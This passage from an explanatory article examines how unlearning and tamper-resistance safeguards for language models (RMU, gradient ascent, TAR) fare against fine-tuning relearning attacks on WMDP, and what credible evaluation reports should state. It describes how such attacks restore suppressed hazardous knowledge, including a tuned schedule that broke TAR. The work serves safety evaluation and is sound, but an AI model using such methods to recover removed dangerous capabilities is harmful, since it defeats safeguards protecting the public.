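With RMU, the figure was 7% on the texts to forget and 0.2% on ordinary Wikipedia text. With gradient ascent, it was 4% on the texts to forget and 15% on Wikipedia, so gradient ascent affected unrelated text more than the text it targeted.

They then ran the same relearning attack on eleven of the models. The table shows the results for eight of them. Accuracy is the average over the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

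| Unlearned models | Share of accuracy lost in unlearning | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods that hardly changed the model | Under 1% | 1 to 1.7 times the original | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU | 48% | Unchanged | 27.4 points |
| Adaptive RMU | 54% | Unchanged | 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA | 55% to 59% | Roughly 100 to 1,000 times the original | 0 to 1.2 points |

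The models in the bottom row could no longer predict ordinary text, so their small gains in the last column are not evidence that the methods had removed the knowledge. Models that damaged could not have used whatever knowledge remained. The top-row models gained equally little because they had lost almost nothing that an attack could restore. The RMU model, by contrast, probably regained all the accuracy it had lost. The bottom-row models had fallen to about 25% after losing at least 55% of their accuracy, so the original model must have scored around 56%, and RMU had lowered its score by about 27 points.

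Gradient ascent doesn't always have this result. When Xiao and colleagues used it on the same base model, retraining brought the biology score back to 69%. Ataee and Triantafillou probably applied it more forcefully, or did less to protect the rest of the model. They also retrained every model by the same modest amount. A collapsed model may first need more training to work again, and the suppressed knowledge might return after that.

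As they acknowledge, their sensitivity measure can't show whether knowledge is gone. The perplexity column would have been enough to detect collapse, and perplexity takes only a few minutes to compute. An evaluator can also test the attacked model on a related subject that the developer meant to preserve. A score of 26% on WMDP-Bio is informative if the model scores 60% on ordinary biology, but if it scores 26% there too, the test shows only that the model is broken.

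### What a credible report has to state

Suppose a developer reports that an unlearned model scored 30% on WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning. Readers can't judge this figure without knowing the attack budget, how many settings the developer tried and over what range, and whether anyone adapted the attack to the defence. The gradual start that broke TAR came from studying why the first attacks had failed, and a search over standard settings might have missed it.

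The report should give the best result over several seeds and the spread between them, because an attack that works in only a third of runs can look weak on average. Running five seeds for each of 40 settings would take 200 runs, which would cost $10,000 at the $50 per run estimated for O'Brien and colleagues' small models. A large model would cost far more. An evaluator could save money by trying every setting once and repeating only the best few, but might drop a good setting that had an unlucky first run.

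Developers should report a model's general performance before the safeguard, after it, and after the attack. If they reported only the last two, a model like TAR would seem to lose little in the attack, because the safeguard had already caused most of the damage.

The developer should also run the same attack on control models, both one with hidden knowledge and a filtered one, and publish their scores.

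The report should plot the score of the best attack found at each budget. For example, it could show that the model reached 31% after 100 steps, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 10,000, while its MMLU score stayed above 60%. Readers could then find the number for the attacker they are worried about, whether that is an amateur or a well-funded company.

### Choosing the best of many attacks

An evaluator who runs 200 attacks and reports the highest score is partly reporting luck. As with a search over prompts, this adds only a few points on a test as long as WMDP-Bio, so it can't explain a rise from 25% to over 60%. On a test of 100 questions, however, the best of just 40 guessing models would typically score about 34%, which could easily be mistaken for a partial recovery.

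As with prompts, the remedy is to choose the settings, the seed and the stopping point using different questions from those used for the reported score. *TamperBench* selected the best of its 40 runs by the same harmfulness score it reported, so its figures are probably slightly too high. Giving the control model the same number of tries also helps, because luck will then raise its best score by a similar amount.

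One run of an attack can score higher than the others because its random seed led the model to regain knowledge, or because the model happened to do well on the test questions. If one run in five produces a model that has really regained its biology knowledge, that model will also do well on new questions, and an attacker can keep it and discard the other four. Testing the chosen model on new questions therefore corrects for chance in the score while still counting a real recovery.
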